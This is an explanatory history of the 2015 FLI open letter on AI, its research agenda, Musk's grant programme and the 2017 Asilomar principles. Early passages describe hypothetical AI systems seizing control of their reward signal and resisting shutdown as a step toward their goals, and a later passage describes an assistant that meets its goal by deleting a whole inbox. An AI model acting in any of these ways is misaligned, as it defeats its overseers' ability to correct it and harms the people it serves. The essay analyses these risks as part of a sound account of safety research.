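Writing the goals down in advance may not be practical. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of putting an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Nobody could write such a function, and it would work badly anyway, because lawmakers assume that sensible humans will interpret their words. Russell gave Quanta Magazine the example of a household robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge and puts the cat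 in the oven.

Rewarding good behaviour can fail in a different way, because a capable system might take control of the reward. Russell explained this with DQN, DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games by trying to raise the score. DQN could act only inside the game, but a robot with an arm could open the console and change the score on the screen.

One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they value. In Russell's example, a robot sees its owner get up, grind some brown beans, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. The method is limited because it assumes that people act more or less rationally. A robot that watched a smoker trying to quit might conclude that the smoker wanted more cigarettes.

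The second long-term problem in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" was that a system might resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task cannot complete it once someone has turned it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes a useful step towards almost any goal. The paper used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not behave this way, and said that research on them looked tractable.

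The document discusses the intelligence explosion last, and cautiously. It quotes the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which reported "overall skepticism" about the idea but still recommended more research on it. It comes closest to discussing extinction when it quotes a passage from a Stanford study about whether people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity".

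Self-improving systems also make verification harder. Ideally, a program would prove that its improved successor was safe before switching to it. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about systems as powerful as itself, so the obvious way of doing this fails. The letter's research agenda left open whether anyone could solve this problem.

### The insurance argument

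Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued for the long-term research without claiming that human-level AI was near. They acknowledged that researchers' estimates of its probability varied widely, but said few would confidently call it negligible. They wrote that the probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, and compared the research to home insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably never burn down.

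As a warning to sceptics, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert can be wrong to rule something out, but it does not make human-level AI likely. Many past predictions about AI have been too optimistic. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) pointed out that the field's most promising applications had long remained 10 or 20 years away.

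An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose there is a 5% chance of human-level AI in some period, and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. A measure that reduces the risk by some percentage is worth that percentage of $1 trillion.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Cost | Share of the danger removed | Expected benefit |
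|---|---|---|---|
| Research that helps a little | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| Research that hardly helps | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| A long pause in building AI | $2 trillion | 1 in 2 | $500 billion |

In the first row, the benefit is 100 times the cost, even though human-level AI is unlikely and the research makes only a small difference. This is the paper's point, and it is a good one. In the second row, the probability of human-level AI is the same, but the research returns only a tenth of what it costs. The research therefore needs a reasonable chance of working, in addition to a non-negligible probability of human-level AI. Home insurance pays out a known sum if the house burns down, but we don't know whether safety research will work.

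The third row shows that the argument does not justify expensive measures. With a 50% chance of human-level AI, the same pause would be worth $5 trillion, far more than it would cost. But the case would then depend on how high the probability is, and the insurance argument is appealing because it avoids that question. Treating the loss as infinite also makes the argument useless, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense.

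It also does not settle when to start. If human-level AI is a century away, researchers might do better to wait until they know what the systems will look like. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, published an account of the letter that argued against waiting. It put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away and said researchers would need all of that time.

### Whether signing the letter endorsed the document

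In AI Magazine, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here". Read literally, this means everyone who signed the letter supported research on superintelligence and the intelligence explosion. The letter itself suggests weaker support, since its signatories recommended more research of a general kind and referred to the research priorities document for examples. That document states that its list is not exhaustive.

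Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed the letter, and the document cites the work of both on the dangers of superintelligence. LeCun and Etzioni also signed, although both were sceptical of such warnings and argued against them elsewhere. It is much more likely that all four agreed with the letter's general recommendation, with different pitfalls in mind, than that they all considered superintelligence a serious danger.

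The document quotes a 1994 paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". Both signed the letter.

The test does not show that the sceptics rejected the long-term part of the document, because a person can think a danger is remote and still want somebody to study it. Selman, who contributed to both texts, held roughly this view. He told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that investigating it was a job for "a few people".

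A signature on the 2015 letter is good evidence that someone wanted more research on making AI safe and useful, but weak evidence of what they thought about superintelligence. For future lab leaders who signed, such as Legg, evidence of those views has to come from what they said elsewhere.

### How the press described the letter

Many reporters turned the recommendation into a promise. The BBC headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is wrong on both counts, since the signatories made no pledge to restrain research and wanted more of it. Statt wrote for the technology site CNET that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress". Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal*, wrote that the signatories were promising AI would not end humanity and that FLI wanted more regulation, but neither claim matches the letter's text.

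Other accounts were more accurate. Griffin described the letter as a call for research, and *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported that the signatories wanted a renewed focus on safety and ethics.

Popular Science criticized the BBC and CNET for relying on old quotations from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, another signatory, instead of interviewing the researchers involved. Selman told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to calm the public alarm such stories created. Krakovna was dismayed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence, because FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

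The reporters had some reason to connect the letter with human extinction. Hawking had told the BBC weeks earlier that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the letter, presented it as a response to such concerns in *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, published in The Conversation. FLI's stated purpose was to reduce existential risks. When Musk announced his $10 million for safety research a few days later, he spoke of scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. In Galef's announcement, FLI listed the BBC and CNET reports as sample coverage and did not correct them.

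The mistake lasted. A year later, IBTimes UK still described the letter as a pledge that AI would not grow beyond human control.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also responded to the charge that their research agenda was "anti-AI", which they said they "vigorously contest". They argued that more capable AI would have a greater effect on society and that AI researchers had a duty to make that effect beneficial, which they thought was possible. The letter supports them, since it has more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers and recommends additional AI research.

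The accusation fits some of the signatories' other remarks better. In January 2016, ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award for anti-technology ideas to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees (ITIF 2016). It criticized Musk for comparing AI to "summoning the demon", but conceded that hardly anyone invested as much as he did in advancing AI research.

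## Musk's ten million dollars for safety research

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released the letter, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for the kind of research it recommended. FLI awarded grants worth about $8.7 million in two rounds, in 2015 and 2018. At most $8 million of this was Musk's money, and it is unclear from FLI's published accounts whether he paid the rest of the pledge.

### The pledge

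Musk gave the letter as his reason for the donation. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, republished on a robotics website as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). He added that he agreed with them and was "today committing $10M". This was a commitment in the strict sense, unlike a signature on the letter, because others could check whether he paid. The announcement included a sum and a purpose but no payment dates.

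Some early accounts implied that the payment was complete. CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, wrote on the same day that he "has provided" the money. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) reported that he had already donated it. On FLI's website, Galef (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that Musk had "decided to donate" the money and called this a pledge. "Pledge" is the safer word because FLI planned to use the money over several years and in more than one round.

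### The call for proposals and the review

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a competition for the money the same month. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years. Applicants could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a new research centre on AI policy. Research that only made AI more capable was ineligible. FLI wanted work that ordinary funders would pass over as too long-term or speculative. It wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much academic research.

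Initial applications were due on 1 March. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) counted about 300, requesting a total of about $100 million. FLI later put the total at $105 million, more than 17 times the sum on offer. It invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards.

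Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, helped choose which safety research proposals received grants. He joined the review panel while he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which was considering its own contribution. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these proposals would not have advanced without him. About eighteen months later, he spoke at Asilomar as an OpenAI researcher.

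### Why a second funder joined

FLI had more good proposals than it could pay for. It could use at most $6 million of Musk's money in this round, and it had to spend that at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy explained that this yearly limit made it almost impossible to spend the whole budget if any chosen project lasted only one or two years.

If the panel had chosen projects costing $2 million in the first year, with half of that going to one-year projects, the remaining projects would have used only $1 million of the $2 million available in the second year. FLI could not have spent the other $1 million on more work in the first year.

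Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which allowed FLI to fund shorter projects without running into this problem. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year limit. The two contributions gave FLI up to $7,186,000, 83.5% of it from Musk.

### The 37 awards

FLI announced 37 winning teams on 1 July 2015. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark 2015) described them as "recommended for funding", with about $7 million to follow over three years. They were "recommended" because the money sat in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a charity makes grants on someone else's advice. FLI chose and monitored the projects, and the fund made the payments.

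FLI has published several totals for this round. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the 37 amounts listed there add up to $6,704,830. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later FLI web page, gives $6.5 million, possibly because later instalments depended on a project's progress. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* probably combines Musk's entire pledge with Open Philanthropy's contribution, since the text below it describes awards of about $7 million.

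The 37 itemised awards totalled $6,704,830, an average of about $181,200. Without the largest grant, of $1,500,000, the average was about $144,600. The median of all 37 was $125,000.

The project titles suggest the following division:

| Kind of work | Awards | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Joint Oxford and Cambridge centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
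| Policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 | 11% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

A few projects could go in either of two rows. Moving Michael Wellman's $200,000 study of AI threats to the financial system out of the technical group, for example, would lower that group's share to 57%. FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science and 15% on education, so technical work received somewhat more than planned and education received much less.

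The centre received the largest grant. Bostrom led the proposal, and his Future of Humanity Institute was to run the centre with CSER. The centre would study the long-term effects of AI, what very capable systems would mean for strategy, and which policies could reduce the risks. The University of Oxford claimed in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

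The three largest awards went to members of FLI's scientific advisory board: Bostrom, Russell ($342,727) and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova ($275,000). Together their projects received almost a third of the money. This is a fair reason for concern about conflicts of interest, and it is hard for others to check how FLI dealt with any conflicts because it did not name its outside reviewers.

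There are also innocent explanations. Few established researchers worked on these questions in 2015, and FLI had already recruited many of them. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final panel meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety community. Selman, a member of the conference's organising committee, received $24,950, the second-smallest award.

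### Four of the projects

Paul Christiano received $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In his view, a system that asks a person to approve every decision is safe but slow, while one that pursues a fixed goal without supervision is fast but dangerous if the goal is wrong. He proposed a system that would do what its operator would have done if involved.

For example, an email assistant whose goal is an empty inbox can succeed by deleting everything, while one that asks about each message saves no time. Christiano's version would predict how its owner would have handled each message and then do the same. The project had to solve two problems. A wrong prediction could cause harm, and in some fields the decisions would be too complicated for an unaided operator to judge, so there would be no good human decision to predict.

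Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to study how machines could learn what people value from imperfect behaviour. The main weakness of inverse reinforcement learning was its assumption that people act rationally. Evans and his colleagues wanted to address this with algorithms that allowed for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning. They planned to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own accounts of their preferences.

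Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for mathematical work on AI systems more capable than any that existed. Her team took as its example Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before a rocket reached space. The team wanted to improve simple models of "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction. It also planned to study what happens to a system's goal when its picture of the world changes. For instance, a machine told to protect "the people in the building" would still need to recognise those people after it had learned to describe the building entirely as particles.

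Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project at MIRI, received $49,310 to investigate when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress would come in sudden jumps. The team had already made a preliminary estimate of the brain's computing performance, which could help predict when computers would match it. It was also collecting historical cases of abrupt technological progress. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the grant and a smaller one from the Future of Humanity Institute to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

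Christiano had moved to OpenAI by the time the grantees met at Asilomar in January 2017. Conn listed him as a speaker on both control and education. Evans, Russell and Rossi spoke on learning human values. Christiano's small academic grant came shortly before his job at OpenAI, but there is no evidence that one led to the other. His earlier work with Amodei on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a more direct connection to OpenAI.

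### The second round

FLI announced another competition in December 2017. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that other funders and research groups had entered the field since 2015 but mostly worked on near-term problems. FLI therefore limited the new round to research relevant to AGI.

| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 300 | 181 |
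| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Average award | $181,200 | $200,000 |
| Share of the requested money awarded | 6% | 4% |

Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the largest awards, at $276,000 each. Dafoe's award funded a programme on AI governance. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would lead competing developers to keep a safety agreement, a question close to the coordination problem Hassabis had raised at Asilomar. Evans received another $225,000.

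Musk paid for the awards themselves. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in May 2017, mainly to help it run another call for proposals.

### Whether Musk paid the full amount

The two rounds account for up to $8 million of the pledge, with up to $6 million in 2015 and $2 million in 2018. FLI may have awarded less of Musk's money than that. If all of Open Philanthropy's contribution went to the awards listed in 2015, Musk's share of them was about $5.5 million, which would bring his total to about $7.5 million.

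On the day of the first awards, Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on the areas that proved most promising. The second round used half of that. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, described both rounds as part of the $10 million that Musk had "pledged", but did not say what would happen to the other $2 million.

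FLI's spending figures are another partial check. It spent $2.9 million in 2015, including about $2.6 million (89%) on research grants, mostly as first instalments. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gives total spending of $3 million, including $2.25 million (75%) on AI research projects. In both reports, FLI thanks Musk for a generous donation but doesn't state how much it had received from him by then.

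Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that the Musk Foundation later sent FLI $4 million. This could include money left over from the pledge, but it could equally be a separate gift. Tax records may not settle the question, because, as Quartz reported, Musk's foundation made much of its giving through donor-advised funds, which can make grants anonymously. The evidence supports saying that Musk pledged $10 million and funded two rounds of grants worth up to $8 million, but it does not establish whether he gave the full $10 million.

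### What the grants produced

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the first round with over 40 academic publications, 15 workshops and five courses in a year and a half. These figures measure activity, and some of the papers would probably have appeared without the money. Open Philanthropy tried to work out which projects had needed it.

Daniel Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy was less impressed by six policy and strategy projects and by eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It thought at least some in each group were somewhat likely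 to have gone ahead anyway.

Open Philanthropy also looked at what its own contribution had added. About eight projects had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

These were quick judgments, and Open Philanthropy had low confidence in them. They were also not independent, because Dewey had helped FLI run the competition and had co-written the research priorities document it was based on. His doubts are therefore more informative than his praise. By his figures, 13 of the 37 projects were clearly promising, which is respectable for speculative research but much less impressive than the total number of papers.

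The competition may have influenced larger funders. Russell persuaded the NSF to use similar language in one of its own calls for proposals, and Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the 2015 letter. If so, the letter may have influenced the NSF more than Musk's money did.

### Objections and replies

The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Musk had given the money "to help save the world – or so he thinks". Much of the press treated the programme as a defence against killer robots. Tegmark replied that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real problems. The awards support him, since most of the money went to subjects such as verification, machine learning and explaining a system's decisions.

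Open Philanthropy, itself one of the funders, raised the more basic objection that nobody knew which research would be useful for systems that did not yet exist, so all of it might turn out to be irrelevant. It responded by supporting many approaches at once and valuing the new researchers as much as their results. This is reasonable for a first round of grants, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because a project with no useful findings can still count as having helped build the field.

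Another concern was that applicants would present work they already planned to do as safety research. Open Philanthropy became more worried about this after seeing the first projects. FLI called the practice "fishing for money" and said in the 2018 call that it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake. The rule helps only if reviewers can identify these proposals, and a researcher who has long worked on software verification may honestly believe that the work makes AI safer.

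The small size of the grants also caused problems. They averaged about $60,000 a year over three years, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped overheads, the share a university takes for running costs, at 15%. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two stages.

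Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. Only one award, $121,642 to Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, had deep networks in its title. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning work was the programme's most important gap, because the future lab leaders' companies built their systems on deep learning.

Open Philanthropy also considered whether more attention to AI risk could lead to harmful regulation, but it expected the research to make such regulation less likely on balance. Its other complaints were about how FLI, then run almost entirely by volunteers, had managed the competition. The schedule was too tight, some applicants did not know which topics were eligible, and Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimates had implied.

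### Whether the money started a funded field

The Future of Life Institute claims on its *Finances* page that Musk provided the first money for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety". Open Philanthropy agreed that this was the field's first formal call for proposals and that its grants were the first explicitly aimed at mainstream academics. This narrower claim is credible. Before 2015, computer science professors who wanted to work on AI safety had no open grant competition to enter.

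Others had funded AI safety research before Musk. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute already employed people to study advanced AI, and Tallinn had co-founded CSER and paid for the Puerto Rico conference. These were small groups with specialist donors. Musk's pledge brought in researchers at universities such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, who could have studied other subjects and applied for funding elsewhere.

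Without Musk's money, the field would probably have found other funding soon. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the pledge, and had the means to run its own programme. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, three times Musk's pledge, and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Musk's money may have brought academic funding forward by a year or two, and perhaps made the subject look like a safer choice for other donors.

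Later programmes were much larger. The Future of Life Institute launched a $25 million grant programme for research on existential risks from AI. In 2025 its grants to charitable organisations totalled $26.7 million, about ten times its research grants in 2015, although not all of this was for AI safety. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The total has since risen to £27 million, more than three times Musk's pledge at recent exchange rates, and the first 60 teams have received awards.

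Funding for the whole field must have grown by more than any one of these programmes shows. The sources of the money have changed too. Anthropic is among the backers of the Alignment Project, and FLI no longer accepts donations from companies trying to build AGI, including Musk's.

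## How the Asilomar principles were written and what they say

FLI drafted the Asilomar principles, attendees at the 2017 conference rewrote them, and FLI kept only the statements that at least 90% of attendees supported. The 90% threshold helped people with opposing views agree on a list, but it also favoured wording that they could interpret differently.

### From existing reports to a final survey

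FLI wanted to discover whether the AI community had a shared vision for the technology. The Future of Life Institute described the drafting as follows:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference, collected corrections and additional principles, and revised the list heavily.
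4. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list. They wrote several new principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the guests on every version and kept 23 principles, each with at least 90% support.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, attended the conference. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had already published principles, and that he signed FLI's list because it consolidated these efforts. He compared it to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The comparison is generous, because a good meta-analysis explains how its sources were chosen and weighed, and FLI's account does not name the reports its organisers read.

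The groups discussed the drafts over lunch. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". The moderator at his table, a Harvard professor, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct afterwards. Alexander heard that some guests elsewhere rolled their eyes at the project, while other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious.

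The guests must have rejected some proposals, since competing versions of a principle could not all go into the final list. FLI's account leaves out the rejected proposals and the vote on each principle. A few phrases in the final text look like concessions. Principle 6 says AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and principle 13 rules out only "unreasonable" limits on people's liberty. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the guests added these qualifications or FLI included them from the start.

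A later conference at Asilomar used a different procedure. More than 100 experts met there in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference secretariat then adopted a separate set of "Asilomar Principles". A secretariat can keep a proposal that many guests dislike, but its list is weaker evidence of what the guests believed.

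### What a 90% rule selects for

With 100 voters, a principle needs 90 supporters, so 11 objectors are enough to remove it. With 150 voters, roughly the number of guests at Asilomar, 16 objectors are enough. A small group with a common interest, such as employees of a few AI companies, could therefore have kept out any principle that was expensive for them. There is no evidence that any group did this. The objectors would not have needed to organise, since 16 people who separately disliked a proposal would have had the same effect.

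The rule also favors vague wording. Suppose 100 guests all want laboratories to cooperate on safety, but 40 want outside inspectors, 35 want laboratories to exchange test results, and 25 want only informal contact. If each guest supports only their preferred version, none comes close to 90 votes. The sentence "laboratories should cooperate" gets all 100, even though the guests disagree about how.

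FLI's first list had a similar bias before anyone voted, because the organisers built it from areas where existing views overlapped. None of the final principles requires a laboratory to admit inspectors, publish its spending on safety or stop at a certain level of capability. This could be due to the drafting method or to a lack of interest in such measures in 2017.

Some principles would require sacrifices from companies that took them literally. Under principle 10, a company should not release a highly autonomous system without assurance that it will follow human values. Under principle 23, it should not build superintelligence mainly for its own benefit. These may have passed because the sacrifices seemed distant, as nobody at Asilomar had a superintelligence.

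Each principle can have high support even if few people support the whole list. If 100 people vote and 10 object to each of the 23 principles, there are 230 objections, enough for every voter to oppose two principles. If the objections were spread at random, only about 9% of voters (0.9²³) would support all 23. The same people probably objected repeatedly, so the actual share was probably higher, but it cannot be calculated from the 90% figure.

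Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and two signatories interpreted it differently. Weld, the computer scientist who had written with Etzioni about the safety of autonomous agents, agreed with it but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville concluded from it that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that.

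### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) divided the principles into five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The table paraphrases FLI's published text.

| Group | Principle | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1. Research goal | AI research should aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| | 2. Research funding | Investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use |
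| | 3. Science-policy link | AI researchers and policy-makers should have a constructive exchange |
| | 4. Research culture | Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency |
| | 5. Race avoidance | Developers should work together so that nobody skimps on safety |
| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | AI should stay safe and secure for as long as it is in use |
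| | 7. Failure transparency | If an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
| | 8. Judicial transparency | A system used in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit |
| | 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders share responsibility for the moral implications of advanced AI |
| | 10. Value alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that people can be sure match human values |
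| | 11. Human values | AI should respect people's dignity, rights and freedoms, and the variety of their cultures |
| | 12. Personal privacy | People should be entitled to see and control the data they produce |
| | 13. Liberty and privacy | The use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably restrict liberty |
| | 14. Shared benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| | 15. Shared prosperity | All of humanity should benefit from the wealth that AI creates |
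| | 16. Human control | Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI |
| | 17. Non-subversion | Power gained from controlling highly advanced AI should improve civic processes, not subvert them |
| | 18. AI arms race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI |
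| | 20. Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth and deserves matching care and resources |
| | 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact of a risk |
| | 22. Recursive self-improvement | Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict safety and control measures |
| | 23. Common good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all humanity, not one state or organisation |

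Most of the principles use the word "should", and only those on liberty (13), risks (21) and recursive self-improvement (22) use "must". Few of the principles specify who has to act. Principle 5 is addressed to "teams developing AI systems", but principle 21 requires planning for catastrophic risks without making anyone responsible.

### Money, competition and safety standards

Principle 2 gives examples of the research that investment in AI should pay for: protecting systems from malfunctions and hackers, preserving people's resources and purpose as work becomes automated, updating the law, and choosing AI's values and legal status. It sets no minimum amount. A company that invests $1 billion in AI follows the principle as written whether it spends $1 million or $300 million on this research. It could also count security work that it needed to do anyway to sell its product.

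Despite its title, principle 5 allows laboratories to race as long as they cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". In 2017 it was hard to tell what would count as cutting corners because, as Gizmodo pointed out, AI research lacked the formal safety standards found in many other technical fields.

The principle addresses the kind of race that Hassabis had warned about on the superintelligence panel, and that Alexander expected if finishing first brought a large advantage. In an example with invented numbers, two laboratories compete, and the first to release a system gains 10. If both test their systems or both skip testing, each has an even chance of being first, for an average gain of 5. A laboratory that skips testing always finishes before one that tests, but an untested release does an average of 3 in damage to each laboratory.

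| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| A skips testing | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by skipping, whether or not B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had skipped. Agreeing with principle 5 does not change these numbers. The laboratories would also need a way to check on each other, or enough trust to do without one. Lin told Conn that a culture of cooperation had to come first, and that creating one in AI would be an "immense challenge".

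### Human values and human control

Principle 10 is technically the most demanding. Designers would need good evidence that a highly autonomous system's goals matched human values and would continue to match them throughout its operation. Good behaviour in a test before release would not be enough if the system could change later. In an interview published in Davey's *Transcript* (2017), Tegmark compared machines with children, who are hard to teach and whose goals change as they grow up. He worried that machines might get bored with helping people, the way children get bored with Lego.

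The principle also does not specify which human values. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to allocate donated kidneys. If the system tries to save as many years of life as possible, it will usually favour younger patients. If it gives weight to waiting time out of fairness, it may choose an older patient who has waited longer. Both policies reflect human values, so an engineer cannot use principle 10 to choose between them. Lin told Gizmodo that the guests had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He said an AI system perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a "terrible technology or even weapon".

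Francesca Rossi, a signatory who worked on AI at IBM, wanted value alignment to apply to systems that work closely with people as well as highly autonomous ones. Her version would cover a program that advises a doctor, even if the doctor makes the final decision.

Principle 16 requires that humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, but not that a human approve every decision. If a bank's directors let an AI system decide on loans, they have made that choice, although the applicants had no say. Aguirre gave Gizmodo the example of Google Maps, which he usually let choose his route. After an hour without moving in a traffic jam caused by a mudslide, with the app still estimating a 48-minute trip, he ignored it and took a long way round. The principle does not clearly require that the bank's applicants, or even its directors, be able to override the system as he did.

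Lin thought the right amount of control depended on the decision. He told Conn that people do not blame a driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car, but if a self-driving car does the same thing, the harm can look premeditated because someone programmed or trained the response. Keeping a human in control would make it clearer who was responsible, but a human may react too slowly to prevent the crash.

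### Weapons and catastrophic risks

Principle 18, the shortest of the 23, opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not ban the weapons themselves. A company could sell targeting software to one army and argue that there was no race because no rival was buying it. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who also signed the 2015 letter, was worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Such a weapon would be just as dangerous to civilians if only one country had it. The Future of Life Institute's later pledge on these weapons is firmer, stating that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine.

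Under principle 21, efforts to reduce a risk must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin objected that this was ambiguous, since the effort could depend on the probability of the event, the amount of damage, or the product of the two. He gave Conn the example of a catastrophe affecting everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million.

If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 lives, which might justify a modest safety programme. Including a quadrillion future people who would otherwise have lived raises the expected loss to 10 million lives, which seems to justify almost any expense. Two laboratories could therefore accept the same principle and estimate of the danger but spend very different amounts. The principle's mention of existential risks suggests that the future matters, but the principle doesn't specify how much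 weight to give it.

### Self-improvement and superintelligence

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity. This also covers a program that copies itself across the internet without getting smarter. The principle does not define the measures. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI system to write code for training its successor. One manager might require an engineer to approve every change, another might disconnect the system from the internet, and a third might keep a record of what it did. Each could call the measure strict, but a record would not stop a dangerous change before it happened.

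The managers could also argue that the principle did not apply because they had designed the system to write software, and improving AI was just one use for it. If the principle covers only systems built for self-improvement, a laboratory could reach the same result with a general-purpose programming system and no special precautions. In either case, the wording permits recursive self-improvement as long as the required measures are in place.

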